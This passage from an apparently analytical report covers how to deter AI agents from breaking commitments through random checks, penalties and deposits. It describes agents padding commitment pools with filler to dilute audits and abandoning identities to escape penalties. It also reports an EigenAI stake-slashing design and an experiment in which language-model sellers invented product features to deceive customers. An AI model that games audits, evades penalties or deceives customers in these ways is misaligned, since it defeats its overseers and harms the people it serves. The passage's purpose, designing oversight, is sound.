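If filler earns nothing, b is zero and the expected loss is kA/(N + F), which shrinks towards zero as the agent adds filler, so the forfeiture does not prevent dilution. If b is positive, the expected loss approaches kb instead. The expected loss is an average of kA/N, its value before padding, and kb, weighted by the numbers of original and filler commitments. If kA/N and kb are both at least g, no amount of filler can make the breach profitable.

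In the running example A is 100, so kA/N is 20 points. The forfeiture prevents padding if b is at least g/k, or 5 points. With 35 pieces of filler at 5 points each, the agent would lose 12.2 points on average by breaking its promise, compared with 4.4 if filler earned nothing. Small credits hardly help. At 1 point each, breaking the promise becomes profitable with 13 pieces of filler instead of 11.

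An agent that earned 5 points for every status message would pad its pool even if it had nothing to hide. The usual remedy for score inflation is to give easy promises no credit, but this also removes the protection that forfeiture provides.

A deposit avoids this conflict. Suppose the agent must deposit 5 points for each commitment it declares, and loses the entire deposit after one proven breach. A pool of 45 then puts 225 points at risk, which is what the inverse-probability rule requires, and filler earns no credit. An honest agent gets the deposit back at the end of the period. It loses only the use of the points, which for a pool of 45 is worth about 0.2 points a week if capital costs 0.1% a week.

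The deposit must be somewhat larger if the agent is tempted to break several commitments, because it can lose the deposit only once. With four risky commitments among the original ten, the agent would gain 40 points by breaking them all and lose an average of 33 from a 50-point deposit. A deposit of 6 points per commitment would raise the average loss to 40.

### What an agent can lose

No rule can take more from an agent than it has. Let W be the most that the agent can lose, including its deposit and the value of its reputation. The penalty can then keep up with the pool only until XM/k reaches W. Beyond that, the expected loss is kW/M, and the breach becomes profitable once

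M > kW/g.

This is the original threshold with W in place of L. If the 100 points in the running example are all the agent has, the threshold stays at 20 and the rule has no effect. If the agent could lose 500 points, the threshold would rise to 100, and the agent would gain from padding only if it lost less than about 0.026 points on each piece of filler.

W may be very small for an agent that can abandon its identity. If the agent would lose only 30 points by registering again and rebuilding its record, it can escape a penalty of 225 by doing so, and a loss of 30 is too small to deter the breach even in the original pool. A deposit doesn't have this weakness, because the enforcer already holds the money when the agent disappears.

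Medicare law makes a similar distinction. A provider can usually spread a large repayment over six months to three years, or up to five years in extreme hardship. The law withholds this option if the government suspects the provider may go bankrupt or close, or if there are signs of fraud.

A penalty that has reached its limit also does nothing to discourage worse breaches. Polinsky and Shavell note that penalties should rise with the harm, so that people choosing between offences have a reason to pick the less harmful one. If an agent in a pool of 45 has only 225 points to lose, a breach that gains it 10 already carries the maximum penalty. A breach that gains it 25 carries the same penalty and leaves it 15 points ahead on average.

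#### Forfeited deposits in EigenAI

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system that relies on a deposit from each independent operator that runs language models for customers. For every answer, the operator publishes an encrypted copy and a signed receipt. Anyone can dispute the answer during a fixed period.

There are two kinds of check. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun the request but cannot impose a penalty. In a full challenge, a larger committee reruns it and votes on whether the answers match exactly. If fewer than about two-thirds of the committee confirm the operator's answer, the operator forfeits its stake, part of which goes to the challenger and the verifiers.

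The paper writes the expected result of cheating as

(1 − π)G − πS,

where π is the chance of a challenge, G the gain from cheating and S the forfeited stake. This is negative when π exceeds G/(G + S), the deterrence condition for a cheat that loses its gain when caught. The caption of the paper's payoff diagram gives G/S instead, the condition for one that keeps it.

A fixed stake becomes too small if π, the chance of a check, falls. In a pool of 45, where that chance is 4.4%, the paper's formula requires a stake above 215 points. EigenAI has some protection against this because customers can challenge answers they distrust. Usage fees may also help pay for light audits, so the audit budget could grow with the number of requests.

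The design depends on checks that almost never go wrong. Alves and colleagues fixed the hardware, software and random seed so that honest runs would give identical answers. All 10,000 test runs on one type of chip matched, but runs on two different types did not. The experiments measured repeatability and speed, not whether the threat of losing a stake deters operators. Many commitments, such as a promise to write a good translation, have no single correct output to compare against.

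### Honest failures and mistaken checks

Large, rare penalties make the results of honest agents much less predictable. In this example, the agent tries to keep its difficult promise but fails 30% of the time, and the enforcer makes two checks and sets the intended penalty at 10 points. The last column shows a different agent, which keeps every promise but whose checker wrongly reports a breach in 2% of checks.

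| Pool size | Penalty per breach | Average time between penalties for honest failure | Average loss per period from honest failure | Standard deviation of that loss | Average loss per period from checker errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 17 periods | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 45 | 225 | 75 periods | 3 | 26 | 9 |
| 100 | 500 | 167 periods | 3 | 39 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,667 periods | 3 | 122 | 200 |

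The average loss from honest failure stays at 3 points, but the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, grows roughly with the square root of the pool size. An agent with 300 points could survive a penalty in a pool of 45 but not in a pool of 100. Polinsky and Shavell add that if people dislike risk, the best fine may be well below the maximum.

Checker errors are worse, because the average loss grows with the pool. The enforcer makes two checks whatever the pool's size, so it makes the same number of mistakes, but each mistaken penalty is larger. An honest monitoring agent with 100 commitments would lose an average of 20 points per period to these errors alone. This discourages filler, as an entry fee of 0.2 points per commitment would, but honest agents with long lists lose those points too.

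The enforcer can reduce these losses by setting X separately for each commitment. If X is 10 for the risky commitment, 1 for each ordinary one and zero for filler, an honest agent loses only 0.38 points per period to checker errors, however much filler is in the pool. But this again requires good estimates of temptation.

Requiring a second check before any penalty is simpler. If two independent checks must agree, and each is wrong 2% of the time, the average loss from errors in a pool of 45 commitments falls from 9 points to 0.18. The enforcer does the extra work only when the first check finds a breach, much as EigenAI requires a full challenge before an operator loses its stake. A second check doesn't help if both checkers make the same mistake, such as when a customer's records are wrong.

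People may also be reluctant to impose severe penalties. Becker suggested that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. A checker who knows that an agent will lose 5,000 points for a slightly late report may likewise decide that the report was on time.

### Whether language-model agents respond to penalties

The inverse-probability rule assumes that an agent treats a 4.4% chance of losing 225 points like a 20% chance of losing 50. According to Becker, this is true only of people who are indifferent to risk. Someone who likes risk would be less deterred by the rarer, larger penalty, and Becker thought data on serious crime in the United States suggested that offenders liked risk.

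The best evidence on language models comes from *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a market built from real product catalogues. Language-model sellers wrote their own listings and could win customers by inventing features, but deceived customers sometimes complained. Complaints above a set level lowered the seller's star rating, which reduced its sales.

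The researchers used a penalty rule similar to the one in this section. They assumed that customers complain less about sellers they trust, so they made the penalty rise as the chance of a complaint fell. The penalty at the highest rating was about 4.6 times as severe as at the lowest. Complaints below a set level brought no penalty, which protected honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty.

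To find out what changed the sellers' behaviour, Yang and colleagues ran 30 sellers for six rounds in each of 30 versions of the market. They tested four models under four conditions:

- no penalty;
- no penalty, with a neutral note asking the seller to review how it had approached its listing;
- the penalty, with the same neutral note;
- the penalty, with a note after a fall in rating telling the seller that its last change had hurt it and should be reversed.

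The penalty alone barely reduced the share of invented features. Adding the pointed note and keeping it visible for the remaining rounds reduced that share by about 60 percentage points in the two open models (Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B) and by 17 to 34 points in the two closed models (GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash). If the note appeared only in rounds after a seller's rating fell, sellers went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered.

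Explaining the rule in advance was much less effective than the pointed note. When the instructions stated in every round that false claims lead to complaints, a lower rating and fewer sales, about half the added features were still invented, compared with between 6% and 31% with the note.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty because the note never mentions honesty and appears only after a real loss. But the note also contains an instruction to the seller, and no group received the pointed note without a penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the instruction. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may infer the consequences without being told.

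These results suggest that rare penalties may not change an agent's behaviour. The sellers faced complaints in every round, and the losses alone still didn't change what they did. An agent that breaks one promise per period has a 26% chance of going six periods without a penalty in a pool of 10, and a 76% chance in a pool of 45. If it learns only from its own losses, it would probably learn nothing during those six periods, however large the penalty. The agent's owner may still read the rules and respond, for example by choosing a more reliable model or reminding the agent of what it could lose.
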